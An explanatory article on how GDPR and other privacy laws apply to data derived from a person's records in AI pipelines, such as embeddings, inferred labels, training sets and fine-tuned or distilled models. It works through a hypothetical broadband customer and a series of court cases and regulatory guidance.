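# Consent Restrictions on Derived Data in AI Pipelines

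## What is derived data, and what can a person restrict?

Derived data are anything an organization computes from a person's data, such as a summary, a score, an entry in a search index, a synthetic example or a trained model. A restriction is any limit that a person or a law sets on the use of data, such as a list of permitted purposes, an expiry date, a refusal or a withdrawal of consent. A restriction is fairly easy to apply to a database row, which a company can find and delete. But AI systems turn rows into derived data, sometimes many times over, and by the time a person says no, the company may no longer need the original row. Whether the restriction can also apply to the derived data depends partly on law and partly on engineering.

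### One chat and what becomes of it

Suppose a customer named Ana loses her internet connection for the third time in a month. She opens her broadband company's support chat, describes the fault, mentions that she works from home, and writes that she is tired of explaining the same thing. In her account settings, she has agreed to let the company use her chats to help her but refused to let it train AI models on them.

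The company first stores the transcript, which is a record about one person and contains every word and Ana's customer number. The company soon also has copies in a backup, a cache and the analytics database.

To help staff find similar cases, software splits the transcript into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings. An embedding preserves much of a passage's meaning, and sometimes enough for software to reconstruct its wording. Each embedding comes from a single chat, and the index normally stores a pointer back to the text so that staff can read what a search finds. That pointer also links the embedding to Ana.

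Next, a classifier or a reviewer on the quality team labels the chat "angry customer". The label keeps very little of the chat, but it adds a judgment about Ana that she never wrote, which makes it inferred data. Whether the law treats such judgments as her data is disputed. The label describes one chat by one person, and it is linked to Ana for as long as it stays attached to that chat.

Software creates the entry in Ana's customer profile by combining the label with her two earlier complaints and her payment history. The entry reads "works from home, likely to cancel." All of these records are about Ana, and the entry is very closely tied to her because its purpose is to let the company treat her differently from other customers, for example by giving her a discount or a longer wait.

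The next use is training, which Ana refused. Suppose the program that exports chats for training reads the table of transcripts but not the table of customers' settings. It takes Ana's chat, replaces her name and customer number with a random code, and pairs the chat with the reply that the quality team liked best. Each row of the training file contains one person's chat with nearly all its words unchanged, and the company can trace Ana's row to her through the list that matches codes to customers. A neighbor who had heard about the three failures might recognize her without the list.

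The company now fine-tunes a model, which means it continues training an existing model on a smaller, specialized set of examples. Ana's row is one of perhaps two hundred thousand, and each example slightly shifts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its replies. The resulting parameters blend the influence of everyone in the file, with no separate row for Ana, and whether anyone can still link them to her depends on the model. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, addressed this situation in Opinion 28/2024, using a customer-service system trained on past conversations as an illustration. The EDPB (2024) found that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters in mathematical form, and that a model is not anonymous if someone could extract that data by means reasonably likely to be used. The board said that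 whether a trained model is anonymous must be assessed case by case.

Finally, the company wants a model that is cheaper to run. It has the fine-tuned model answer a large number of made-up customer questions, then trains a smaller model on the answers, which is called distillation. The smaller model may pick up a pattern that came partly from Ana's chat, such as a way of replying to people who complain for the third time, even though it was never trained on the chat itself. No one could identify which part of that pattern came from Ana. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) points out that each piece of generated content can become training data for yet another model, long after the original consent.

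### Four classes of derived data

*Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) sorts such transformations into four kinds by how they affect the link between a contribution and its contributor. Ana's chat goes through all four. Replicative transformations copy the source, derivative ones interpret or compress it, parametric ones absorb it into a model's parameters, and propagative ones reproduce an earlier system's capability in a new system.

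| Class | In Ana's case | Tracing it to Ana | Taking her part out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicative | Transcript, backups, caches | Usually possible for known copies | Possible for known copies; unlisted ones escape |
| Derivative | Embedding, label, profile entry, training example | Depends on records of what came from what | Possible for a whole item, harder once sources have fused |
| Parametric | Fine-tuned model | Approximate at best, and only with training records | Limited without retraining or validated unlearning |
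| Propagative | Smaller model trained on the first one's answers | Very unlikely without records spanning both models | Deleting the source may change nothing |

The scheme is conceptual, and Ekelhart and colleagues present its entries as technical tendencies, without measurements to support them. Their example follows the contribution of a support worker, who overrides an unsuitable AI reply and grants a hardship exception. The correction goes into a log, becomes an approved model answer, and ends up in a tuned adapter and then in a successor assistant. An adapter is a small add-on to a model, which the company can delete as a unit but not person by person. A customer's data would go through much the same steps. Ana's chat has two contributors, Ana and the employee who answered, so even a willing company may find it hard to remove one person's contribution and keep the other's.

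Their main warning, that protections on the first artifact "do not follow automatically" to the next, applies directly here. A rule that a company must delete its logs after ninety days does little about a model the company tuned on those logs in week two.

### The minimum of law

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, covers personal data, which means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The duties fall mainly on the controller, the organization that decides why and how to process the data. Here, the controller is the broadband company. A contractor that labels chats on the company's instructions is a processor and has its own duties.

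Replacing Ana's name with a code pseudonymizes the chat. Someone with separately held information can still link it to Ana, so it remains personal data in the company's hands. Data are anonymous when they no longer relate to an identifiable person. The GDPR does not cover anonymous data, so restrictions based on the GDPR do not apply to a derivative that is truly anonymous.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) give the newest account of the line between personal and anonymous data. The board adopted them in July 2026 for public consultation and may still revise them. Under the guidelines, the same file can be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another. The labeling contractor must treat the training file as the company does, as personal data. An independent research laboratory that received the file without the list of codes might hold anonymous data, provided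 it had no means reasonably likely to be used to identify Ana and was unlikely to pass the file to someone who did.

Blending people's data into aggregates helps protect individuals, but doesn't guarantee their privacy. The EDPB gives the example of a company that reports €550,000 in total pay for its engineers. An internal report adds that there are six engineers, and that the five in the product team earn €480,000 between them. Anyone who sees both aggregate figures can work out that the remaining engineer earns €70,000. The board puts AI models and synthetic data in the same category because they represent correlations among the original records, and a suitable prompt may reveal something about one individual.

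Not every conclusion about Ana counts, however. One can guess from "green is a popular colour" that a man named Connor likes green, and the guess is personal data about Connor, but the general statement is not. The guidelines use a comparison to separate the cases. Let *D* be the original dataset, *D′* the same dataset without Ana's records, and *A* the process that produces the derivative. If an inference about Ana works equally well from *A(D)* and *A(D′)*, it rests on the population at large. If it works only from *A(D)*, it relies on her records, and if it could also affect her rights and interests, the derivative fails this part of the test for anonymity. A model that predicts cancellation after three failures would probably predict it for Ana whether or not her chat was in the training file. A model that reveals that she works from home when given her name probably could not do so without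 her chat. The test is hard to run on a large model because it would mean training the model twice. The board therefore allows a controller who can neither trace the inference nor make the comparison to show instead that the same conclusion was available from general knowledge.

Processing personal data also needs a legal basis. The GDPR lists six: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party. The company probably doesn't need consent to answer Ana's chat, since it has a contract to fulfill. For training, the realistic options are consent and legitimate interests, and the choice determines the effect of Ana's refusal. If the company relies on consent, it has no legal basis for training on her data once she refuses. If it had relied on legitimate interests from the start, it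 would have had to weigh its interests against hers, and her remedy would have been to object. After an objection, the company must stop unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that override her interests. That exception doesn't apply when a person objects to direct marketing.

On 21 October 2026, the EU member states agreed their position on a package of proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German news report, says a new article would expressly let developers build and run AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent. Many already do so, on disputed legal grounds. None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position only in February 2027. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the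 Council would keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymization. India's data protection act, by contrast, has no legitimate-interests basis, so training a model on data collected for another purpose needs fresh consent unless a statutory exemption applies, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains.

### What Ana can restrict

Ana's settings restrict the purposes for which the company may use her data, allowing help but not training. They rest on a general rule called purpose limitation, under which a controller may collect data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and may not further process it in ways incompatible with those purposes. The company must follow this rule even for customers who never opened the settings page.

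A restriction can also limit how long data is kept. The GDPR allows a controller to keep data in a form that identifies people for only as long as its purposes require. Companies usually set a fixed period to meet this requirement, such as ninety days for chat logs.

Withdrawal is the third kind. Ana may withdraw consent at any time, as easily as she gave it, but what the company lawfully did before then stays lawful. Withdrawal can also require the company to erase the data if it has no other legal ground for keeping them and no exception applies, such as needing them to defend a legal claim. Ana never consented to training, so she has no consent to withdraw for the row in the training file. She would instead ask for its erasure because the processing was unlawful.

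The kinds differ most in their timing. A company can honor a refusal by never making the derivative. Expiry and withdrawal take effect after the embeddings, profiles and models already exist, and they are worth little unless somebody can find those things again. (The GDPR has a narrower term, "restriction of processing", for marking stored data so as to limit their future use, for example while the person and the company dispute their accuracy.)

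### Three questions to keep apart

Arguments about derived data often fail to separate three questions: whether the restriction legally applies to the derivative, whether a record of the restriction arrives with the derivative, and whether the system that holds the derivative can act on the restriction.

The law applies to Ana's transcript, and the company has a record of her settings and can delete the transcript. The law also applies to the training file, because the company can link the row to Ana, and deleting one row is easy. But the export left out her settings, so the file has no record of them. With the fine-tuned model, a careful company may have a complete list of the chats it trained on, with Ana's refusal beside her row, and still have no practical way to remove one chat from the model. A monthly count of complaints, if it is truly anonymous, falls outside the GDPR even if the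 company has good records and could easily recompute the count.

Records tend to get lost when data change hands. Medical research guards against this with data-use agreements, which accompany shared datasets and set conditions for whoever uses them next. In theory, these agreements carry participants' consent through to model development. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) describes how this becomes harder when developers train a single model on decades of repurposed datasets, collected for different purposes under different protocols.

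Models are also passed from one company to another. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research and regulators' guidance on correcting and erasing personal data in machine learning, and concludes that many GDPR requirements are not yet technically achievable. The title refers to models that someone further down the supply chain has built from an earlier model, with too little transparency to trace them. Companies in these chains typically know nothing of participants more than one step away. The GDPR requires a controller to tell each recipient of the data about an erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, but for a model like Meta's Llama, with more than a billion downloads, the exception nearly eliminates the duty.

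That exception is also a reason not to treat the questions as fully independent. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, accepts that the very high cost of retraining may justify rejecting an erasure request. Juliussen, Rui and Johansen hold that a person can demand full retraining. Grasshoff and colleagues describe both views but do not settle the dispute. If the CNIL is right, a company that builds its systems so that removal is expensive also weakens Ana's legal claim to removal.

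## Does the law treat inferences about a person as that person's data?

Ana's broadband company inferred, without her saying so, that she was an angry customer and likely to cancel, and it stored these inferences in her file. In the European Union, they usually count as her personal data because the company has linked them to someone it can identify. Her control over them is still limited, because GDPR rights differ in scope and some cover little beyond the data a person has supplied.

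Disputes about inferences depend on two requirements in the GDPR's definition of personal data: the information must relate to a person, and that person must be identifiable. The EU's Court of Justice, whose reading of the GDPR binds national courts, has ruled on both.

### The Court of Justice cases

In *YS and Others* (2014), three people who had applied for residence permits in the Netherlands asked to see an internal document called the minute. A case officer used the minute to record the applicant's details, such as name, nationality and religion, and to set out the legal reasoning for the proposed decision. The Court held that the details were personal data but that the legal analysis was not. At most, the analysis was information about how the authority had applied the law to the applicant. The right of access is meant to let people check whether their data are accurate and lawfully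 processed, and the Court did not think an applicant could check a legal analysis in that way. Granting access to the analysis would have created a separate right to see government documents.

Companies could argue from this that if an authority's assessment of an applicant is not the applicant's data, a company's assessment of a customer may not be the customer's data either.

*Nowak* (2017) ruled out most of that argument. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked for his marked script. The professional body refused, saying the script was not personal data. The Court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. It read "any information" to include opinions and assessments, provided that they are linked to the person by their content, purpose or effect. The comments were about Nowak's performance, evaluated him, and could affect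 his career. The Court added that they were also the examiner's personal data.

The label "angry customer" easily passes this test. But the Court said Nowak could not use the right to rectification to correct his wrong answers. He could use it if the examiners had mixed up two scripts, or if the comments failed to record what the examiner thought. By the same reasoning, Ana could have the label removed if it belonged to another customer's chat. If the classifier did rate her chat as angry, it is much less clear that she could have the label changed to "tired".

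The Court did not overrule *YS*, and the two judgments are hard to reconcile. One way to do so is to limit *YS* to legal analysis by public authorities, which people can usually challenge in court by other means.

*OT* (2022) concerned the director of a publicly funded body in Lithuania who had not filed a declaration of private interests. The declaration had to name the director's spouse or partner, and the country's ethics commission would have put parts of it online. Although a name is not sensitive in itself, readers could often deduce the director's sexual orientation from it. The Court therefore held that publishing the name counted as processing special category data. The GDPR uses this term for a list of sensitive kinds of information, including health, religion and sexual orientation, which a controller may process only on extra grounds such as explicit consent.

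After *OT*, data can be sensitive because of what someone could work out from them, even if nobody has done so yet. The Court went further in *Lindenapotheke* (2024) and held that orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy were health data, even though a customer might have been buying for somebody else. Taken literally, this covers much ordinary data, since software can make some guess about health or politics from shopping habits or the wording of a chat. The Court has not said how reliable the guess must be. The case is easier when the company has already made the guess. If the broadband company's software recorded that Ana was probably depressed, that entry would be health data.

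The next case, *EDPS v SRB* (2025), is about identifiability. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they were owed compensation. The agency replaced the commenters' names with codes, passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, and kept the key to the codes. Several commenters complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed with them, and the dispute reached the Court.

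The Court held that a comment expressing its author's opinion necessarily relates to the author. It also held that pseudonymized data need not be personal data "in all cases and for every person" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The comments might not have been personal data for Deloitte if it had no realistic means of identifying their authors. But the agency could identify the authors, so it had to tell them about the recipients of their comments at the time of collection.

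Suppose Ana's company sends a coded list of cancellation scores to an analytics firm. Ana's score is her personal data while the company holds it, and the company must tell her who receives it. Whether she has any rights against the analytics firm depends on what else the firm knows. A restriction based on the GDPR can therefore stop applying when the score is passed on, even though the score is the same.

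### Which rights reach an inference

In *Tell me something new*, Custers and Vrabec (2024) examined each GDPR right to see whether it covers inferred data. Like the EDPB, they treat a general statistic as personal data only once someone applies it to a particular person. Even then, a given right may not cover the result, because coverage depends largely on how that right is worded.

The table gives their reading of the text beside the regulators' position. The regulators are the EDPB and its predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, whose guidelines on profiling and portability the EDPB has adopted.

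| Right | Inferred data, per Custers and Vrabec | Categories and profiles, per Custers and Vrabec | Regulators' guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Partly | Partly | Covers inferred data, such as a credit score |
| Rectification | No | No | Covers the profile or score as well as the data behind it |
| Erasure | Yes | No | Covers the profile or score as well as the data behind it |
| Objection | Yes | Yes | Covers profiling |
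| Portability | Probably not | No | Excludes inferred data |

The right of access matters first because Ana can hardly dispute an entry she has never seen. The EDPB's guidelines on access (2023) include inferred data, such as credit scores and the results of a health assessment, in what a controller must hand over. Custers and Vrabec say the right covers inferences "partially" because the GDPR's preamble allows trade secrets and other people's rights to limit what a person receives. They are also unsure whether a company must tell people unprompted that it has generated new data about them. The GDPR requires controllers to inform people about data that came from elsewhere, and Custers and Vrabec think this duty might cover inferences but find the point ambiguous.

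Scholars and regulators disagree about the right to rectification. The Working Party's guidelines on profiling (2018) apply this right to scores as well as their inputs, but their example shows that this may achieve little. A medical practice's software places a patient in the group most likely to develop heart disease. Even if the patient never develops it, the entry may still be correct as a statement of probability. The patient can, however, add a supplementary statement with further information. Ana could likewise add a note to her profile saying that she has no plans to leave, but the company's model could still predict that she will.

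Even where Ana can have the entry "likely to cancel" erased, the chats and payment records that produced it may remain, and the company's software can produce the entry again the next night. To prevent that, she has to object to the profiling itself. The right to object covers both inferences and profiles, but only if the company relies on legitimate interests or a public task. If the company uses the profile to target her with retention offers, she can stop that use without giving reasons, because the right to object to direct marketing also covers profiling used for it.

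The right to portability lets a person take data from one service to another in a machine-readable form, but it covers only data that the person "provided". The Working Party's guidelines on the right (2017) interpret "provided" fairly broadly, to include data that a service observes, such as a search history or the heart rate recorded by a fitness tracker, but not what the service infers from those observations, such as a credit score or an assessment of a user's health. Ana could take her transcripts to a rival broadband company, but not the profile built from them.

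### Trade secrets and other people

The limits on these rights are at least partly deliberate. Custers and Vrabec explain that a narrow reading gives people data they mostly know already, such as their own address, while a broad reading gives them something new but harms someone else's interests. Companies often compete on their profiles, and may argue that anyone who collected enough profiles could reverse engineer the analysis that produced them. TechNet, an American industry association, argued against a broad right of access when Oregon was considering its privacy law in 2023.

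The second difficulty is other people's privacy. According to *Nowak*, an examiner's comments are the examiner's personal data as well as the candidate's. The same applies to a label that a quality reviewer puts on Ana's chat, because it contains information about both Ana and how the reviewer does the job.

The Court has since addressed part of the trade secrets problem. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complex formula was not enough. If the credit agency believed an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to submit the information to the regulator or a court, which would weigh the competing interests. A company can therefore no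 longer withhold an explanation simply by claiming secrecy. But the case concerned an automated decision with real consequences, and a label stored in a customer file may never lead to such a decision.

### The case for a right to reasonable inferences

The most ambitious proposal for closing these gaps is Wachter and Mittelstadt's *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They call inferences "economy class" personal data because people have much weaker rights over them than over the data they supply. In their view, whether people have any control over how others see them matters more than whether an inference counts as personal data.

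On one reading, the Court's judgments in *YS* and *Nowak* both assume that data protection law governs the inputs to an evaluation. It lets people check what data are used and object to unwanted processing, but it does not ensure that the evaluation is right. People who want to contest the outcome must look to the law of the relevant field, such as immigration or employment law. This approach makes sense where such a law applies, but many automated evaluations take place where none does.

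Wachter and Mittelstadt would limit their new right to "high-risk inferences". These include inferences that invade privacy or damage a reputation. They also include predictions and opinions that are hard to verify but that feed into important decisions. Before drawing such inferences, a controller would have to justify:

- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision at hand;
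- whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

A person could then challenge an inference as unreasonable after the fact. A lender that estimated credit risk from how fast applicants scroll through a form might find the first justification the hardest to give, because people could find it unacceptable to lose a loan over their scrolling even if the statistics were sound.

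The proposal would require more of companies than the present law does, and at an earlier stage, but the new right might not cover Ana's profile entry. The prediction that she will cancel is hard to verify, but a longer wait on the phone is probably not an "important" decision, which the proposal defines as one with legal or similarly significant effects. Wachter and Mittelstadt also accept that the right would have to be balanced against trade secrets, intellectual property, freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, so the conflict that troubles Custers and Vrabec would arise again under the new right.

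*A Right to Reasonable Inferences* argued that the GDPR gave too little protection against sensitive inferences. The Court of Justice has since strengthened that protection in *OT* and *Lindenapotheke*, and strengthened the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. None of these rulings requires a controller to show in advance that an inference is reasonable, and the EU has not enacted a general right to such a justification.

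### US states and Australia

Several American state laws explicitly mention inferences, as Custers and Vrabec point out. The California Consumer Privacy Act defines personal information to include inferences that a business draws from other personal information to create a profile of a consumer's preferences, behavior or attitudes. In Opinion 20-303 (2022), the state's attorney general concluded that a business must disclose these inferences to consumers who ask what it knows about them, including inferences it generated internally, even from public records. A business may keep its algorithm secret, but it cannot refuse to disclose the inferences simply by asserting that they are trade secrets.

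California's right to deletion is narrower. It covers information that a business collected *from* the consumer, and an inference comes from the business. If Ana lived in California, she could therefore see the entry "likely to cancel" but could not have it deleted. Custers and Vrabec read the GDPR in nearly the opposite way, with the right to erasure more secure than the right of access.

Under AB 1008, a later Californian law in effect since January 2025, personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that are capable of outputting personal information. A model that cannot output any personal information does not fit this example. The GDPR has no equally direct provision, so regulators have had to work out the status of models from its general definition of personal data. AB 1008 does not explain how a business should delete one person's information from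 a model.

Colorado's privacy rules, in force since July 2023, require a company to get consent before it processes a "sensitive data inference". This is an inference that the company draws from personal data and uses to indicate someone's ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health, sexual orientation or citizenship status, among other things. Location data can become sensitive in this way if a company uses a visit to a mosque to infer the visitor's religion. For people over 13, the company can process the inference without consent only if the purpose is obvious from the context. It must also delete the inference within 24 hours, and it may not share it or use it for anything else. The Colorado rule is easier to apply than *OT*, because it depends on what a company does with the data and not on what somebody could deduce from it.

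Washington State took a similar approach to health in its My Health My Data Act (2023). The act's definition of consumer health data includes information about a person's health that a company derives from non-health information, including "proxy, derivative, inferred, or emergent data". The state attorney general's guidance gives the example of a retailer that calculates a pregnancy score from shoppers' purchases. The score is health data even though a shopping list normally is not. The act's right to deletion is unusually strong because a company that receives a request must pass it on to everyone with whom it shared the data, and they must delete the data too. Of the laws compared here, this act comes closest to making a restriction follow an inference from one holder to the next, but it covers only health data.

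Under guidance from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, an organization that infers personal information from data it already holds is collecting that information, so the rules on collection apply to the inference. Australia's Privacy Act defines personal information to include an opinion about an identifiable person, whether or not it is true. The regulator took the same view of the face templates that 7-Eleven's survey tablets made from photographs of customers. Its 2024 guidance on AI extends the principle to false statements that a model makes up about a real person.

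If generating an inference counts as collecting personal information, an organization may generate only what it reasonably needs for its functions, must do so by fair means, and generally needs consent if the information is sensitive. Ana's company would have to ask whether it needed the entry "likely to cancel" when it created the entry, even if it had collected her chats properly. The GDPR has a similar effect because drawing an inference is itself processing and needs a legal basis. The Australian position, however, rests largely on the regulator's guidance. The government agreed in principle in 2023 to write it into the Privacy Act, but the amendments Parliament passed in 2024 did not do so.

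### The Digital Omnibus and the definition of personal data

While the Court was widening the range of information that relates to a person, the European Commission proposed narrowing when that person counts as identifiable. Its Digital Omnibus, published on 19 November 2025, would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. The Commission estimated that it would save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029, Rijo reports. The package included an article on the legal basis for AI and a revised Article 4(1), under which information would not be personal data for an organization that could not reasonably identify the person it relates to.

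The International Center for Law & Economics, a research center, urged the Commission to adopt the change. It argues that the test should be whether the organization holding the data can realistically identify someone, according to a summary in Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). On this view, a company that holds only codes should not have duties towards people it could never find. The Commission presented the change as taking account of *EDPS v SRB*, and Rijo describes it as codifying that judgment.

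The EDPB and the EDPS opposed it in a joint opinion. White reports that the head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The disagreement is partly about a sentence in the Commission's text, under which information would not become personal for its holder merely because a later recipient could identify the person. The Court had said nearly the opposite in *Gesamtverband Autoteile-Handel* (2023), a case about vehicle identification numbers. It said that data a company cannot link to a person can become personal data for that company too if it makes them available to someone who can identify the person. The Court cited this reasoning again in *EDPS v SRB*.

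That sentence could matter a great deal for inferences. A data broker might hold Ana's cancellation score under a code and sell it to a retailer that can match the code to her account. Under the Court's approach, the broker has to treat the score as personal data when selling it. Under the Commission's, the broker could argue that the GDPR did not apply to it. If that argument succeeded, Ana would have no right to ask the broker for the score or to object to the sale.

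The member states rejected the new definition early. A compromise text dated 20 February 2026 removed it, according to a description of the leaked draft by IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals. The same draft dropped a separate article on pseudonymization, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR*. Agreement on the rest took longer, and at the end of June a minority of governments led by Germany and Poland blocked the Council's text. EDRi, a digital rights network, attributes part of the resistance to governments and companies that wanted more deregulation than the compromise offered (*The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not*, 2026).

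The position that the Council of the EU finally agreed on 21 October 2026 keeps the existing definition of personal data. A Council negotiating text on pseudonymization shows which problem concerned the governments. It adds a paragraph on what happens when an organization passes pseudonymized data to a third party that has, or can obtain, the means to identify people, as in the broker's case. Keeping the definition also leaves *EDPS v SRB* in place, so whether coded data are personal would still depend on who holds them, and the courts would continue to work out the details case by case.

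The European Parliament has not settled its position. Marina Kaljurand, one of the members drafting it, said in July that the reform should not amend the definition of personal data (Tar, 2026, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*). EDRi noted that the first draft report, presented later that month, left some subjects out because the political groups disagreed. Members then proposed more than a thousand amendments on the GDPR and online privacy. The campaign group noyb graded them in GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, and judged that 248 amendments from the center-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group, would weaken privacy and 24 would strengthen it. The grades reflect noyb's own view of what privacy requires, but they suggest that the EPP is some distance from Kaljurand's position.

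Negotiations in Parliament stopped in early December 2026 because of a split within the EPP, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a notice from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv. Parliament had been expected to decide in February 2027, but that date now looks doubtful. Talks with the Council cannot begin until Parliament decides, so the current definition stays in force until then. Ana's label would remain her personal data under either text when held by her broadband company, since the company knows who she is. The outcome matters more for her rights against the companies that receive the label under a code.

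## Do purpose limits and withdrawal reach what was made from the data?

Under the GDPR, purpose limits and withdrawals of consent apply to derived data as long as it is personal data. They cover Ana's embedding, her label and her row in the training file, but the fine-tuned model only if it is not anonymous.

Whether a customer objects before or after training also matters. Ana refused training, so the company broke the law when it trained on her chat. Suppose another customer, Marek, agreed to training but withdrew his consent six months later, when the model was already answering customers. The company did nothing wrong when it trained on his chats, and its duties to him after the withdrawal are much less settled than its duties to Ana.

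### The purpose test

The rule of purpose limitation is in Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR. Article 6(4) explains how to judge whether a new use is compatible with the original purpose when neither the person's consent nor a specific law covers it. The controller must consider:

- any link between the old purpose and the new one;
- the context of collection, especially its relationship with the person;
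- the nature of the data, especially whether they are sensitive;
- the possible consequences for the person;
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymization.

The company collected Ana's chats to repair her connection. Training a support model is fairly closely linked to that purpose, and replacing her name with a code counts as a safeguard. But the context includes what a customer can reasonably expect, and Ana had used a setting that was supposed to keep her chats out of training, so training on them would probably fail the test. It might pass for a customer who had never seen such a setting. The profile entry "likely to cancel" is harder to defend for any customer, because customers complained to get help and the company uses those complaints to decide how well to treat them.

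The Court of Justice applied the test to a copied database in *Digi* (2022). A Hungarian internet and television provider had copied customers' data into a test database after a server failure, and still had the copy when an ethical hacker accessed it more than a year later. The Court held that making the copy could be compatible with the original purpose, since the provider needed a working database to serve its customers. But the provider could not keep the copy for longer than the tests required, even though it could lawfully keep the original for as long as the customers' contracts ran.

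Article 5(1)(b) also treats further processing for scientific research or statistics as compatible with the original purpose, subject to safeguards. A company would have a weak argument that this covers training a model to predict cancellations, even though the model captures correlations across many people. According to the GDPR's preamble, the results of statistical processing should not be used to support decisions about a particular person, and the company wants to use the predictions to make such decisions.

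The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) notes that the compatibility test may be relevant to AI models, but does not analyze the test and leaves national authorities to assess whether it applies. When a developer states its purpose, the board expects it to specify what type of model it is building, what the model should be able to do, and whether it means to sell the model or keep it in-house. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft, also require companies that collect their training data from the web to comply with purpose limitation.

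### What changes on the day of withdrawal

Under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, earlier processing based on consent stays lawful after the consent is withdrawn. Storing the results after the withdrawal still needs a legal basis, because the GDPR counts storage as processing. If a company made an embedding of Marek's chat in March and still stores it in October, after his withdrawal, it needs a legal basis for storing it in October.

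Marek can then ask for erasure under Article 17(1) because he has withdrawn consent, but only if the company has no other legal basis for processing the data. The article covers personal data "concerning" him and makes no exception for data the company computed, so his request can extend to embeddings and labels as well as transcripts. The company can refuse if it needs the data for freedom of expression, a legal obligation or public task, public health, legal claims, or archiving, research or statistics that erasure would seriously impair.

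Under the EDPB's guidelines on consent, the company cannot respond to Marek's withdrawal by announcing that it now relies on its legitimate interests, even though the phrase "no other legal ground" seems to allow it. As Nicosia explains in *When withdrawal cannot be effectively exercised*, a controller may not ask for consent while intending to switch to another legal basis if the person withdraws, because the choice it offered would then have been meaningless.

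Two further duties apply when the data have left the company. Article 19 requires the company to tell recipients about an erasure and, if Marek asks, to tell him who those recipients are. If the company has made the data public, Article 17(2) requires it to take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to tell other controllers that he wants them to erase "any links to, or copy or replication of" the data.

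Both are duties to inform, so the company does not have to make sure that anyone else erases anything. The wording of Article 17(2) also suits replicative derivatives, such as a copied transcript, much better than a label or model that someone else made from it. If Marek finds out that such a derivative exists, he can still ask its holder to erase it under Article 17(1), provided it is personal data in that holder's hands.

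### Passing a withdrawal along a chain

*Proximus* (2022) is the Court's main judgment on how far a withdrawal of consent must be passed on. Proximus, a Belgian telecoms company, published telephone directories using customer details from other operators, including Telenet, and passed those details on to other directory publishers. In January 2019, a Telenet customer asked Proximus to leave his number out of its own and other companies' directories, and Proximus marked his entry as confidential. Later that month, Telenet sent a routine update that did not mark his number as confidential. Proximus's software processed the update automatically, and the number became public again.

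After the customer made a second request and filed a complaint, the Belgian data protection authority fined Proximus €20,000 and ordered it to take corrective action. Proximus argued that the customer should have withdrawn his consent from Telenet, which had collected his details.

The Court disagreed. The customer had given a single consent, and every company in the chain relied on it for the same purpose, so he could withdraw it by contacting any one of them. Asking to be removed from a directory counted as a request for erasure. Authorities could require Proximus to inform Telenet, which had supplied it with his data, and the publishers to which Proximus had passed the data on. They could also require it to take reasonable steps to inform search engines.

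The duty to inform Telenet goes beyond Article 19, which covers only recipients. The Court based it on Articles 5(2) and 24, which require a controller to take appropriate measures to comply with the GDPR and to be able to show that it has complied. A company that deletes derived data without telling its source may receive the same data again with the next update. If Marek asks a contractor to delete his label, the contractor may have to tell the broadband company as well, or the label will return with the next nightly export.

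*Proximus* has limits as a precedent for AI. Every company in the chain held the same name and number and used them for the same purpose. The Court did not have to consider what a recipient should do if it had turned the data into something else or relied on its own legal basis.

### How companies handle erasure now

Most companies struggle with much simpler requests, judging by the EDPB's review of the right to erasure, *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (adopted February 2026). In 2025, 32 data protection authorities examined how controllers respond to erasure requests, nine through formal investigations and 23 through fact-finding alone. The authorities received questionnaire answers from 764 controllers and rated overall compliance as "average".

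The authorities found seven recurring problems. Some controllers had no documented procedure for erasure requests, had not trained their staff adequately, or told people too little about their rights. Some misused the exceptions. Others could not settle on retention periods or had difficulty deleting data from backups. The last problem, which bears directly on derived data, was that some controllers anonymized data instead of deleting them, using techniques that did not work well.

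Each authority chose which organizations to approach, so they are not a representative sample. In most countries the findings rely on the organizations' own reports, so actual compliance may well be lower. None of the seven problems is specific to AI, but a company that cannot find Marek's transcript in its own backups has little chance of finding every embedding and label it made from the transcript.

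### When a model counts as anonymous

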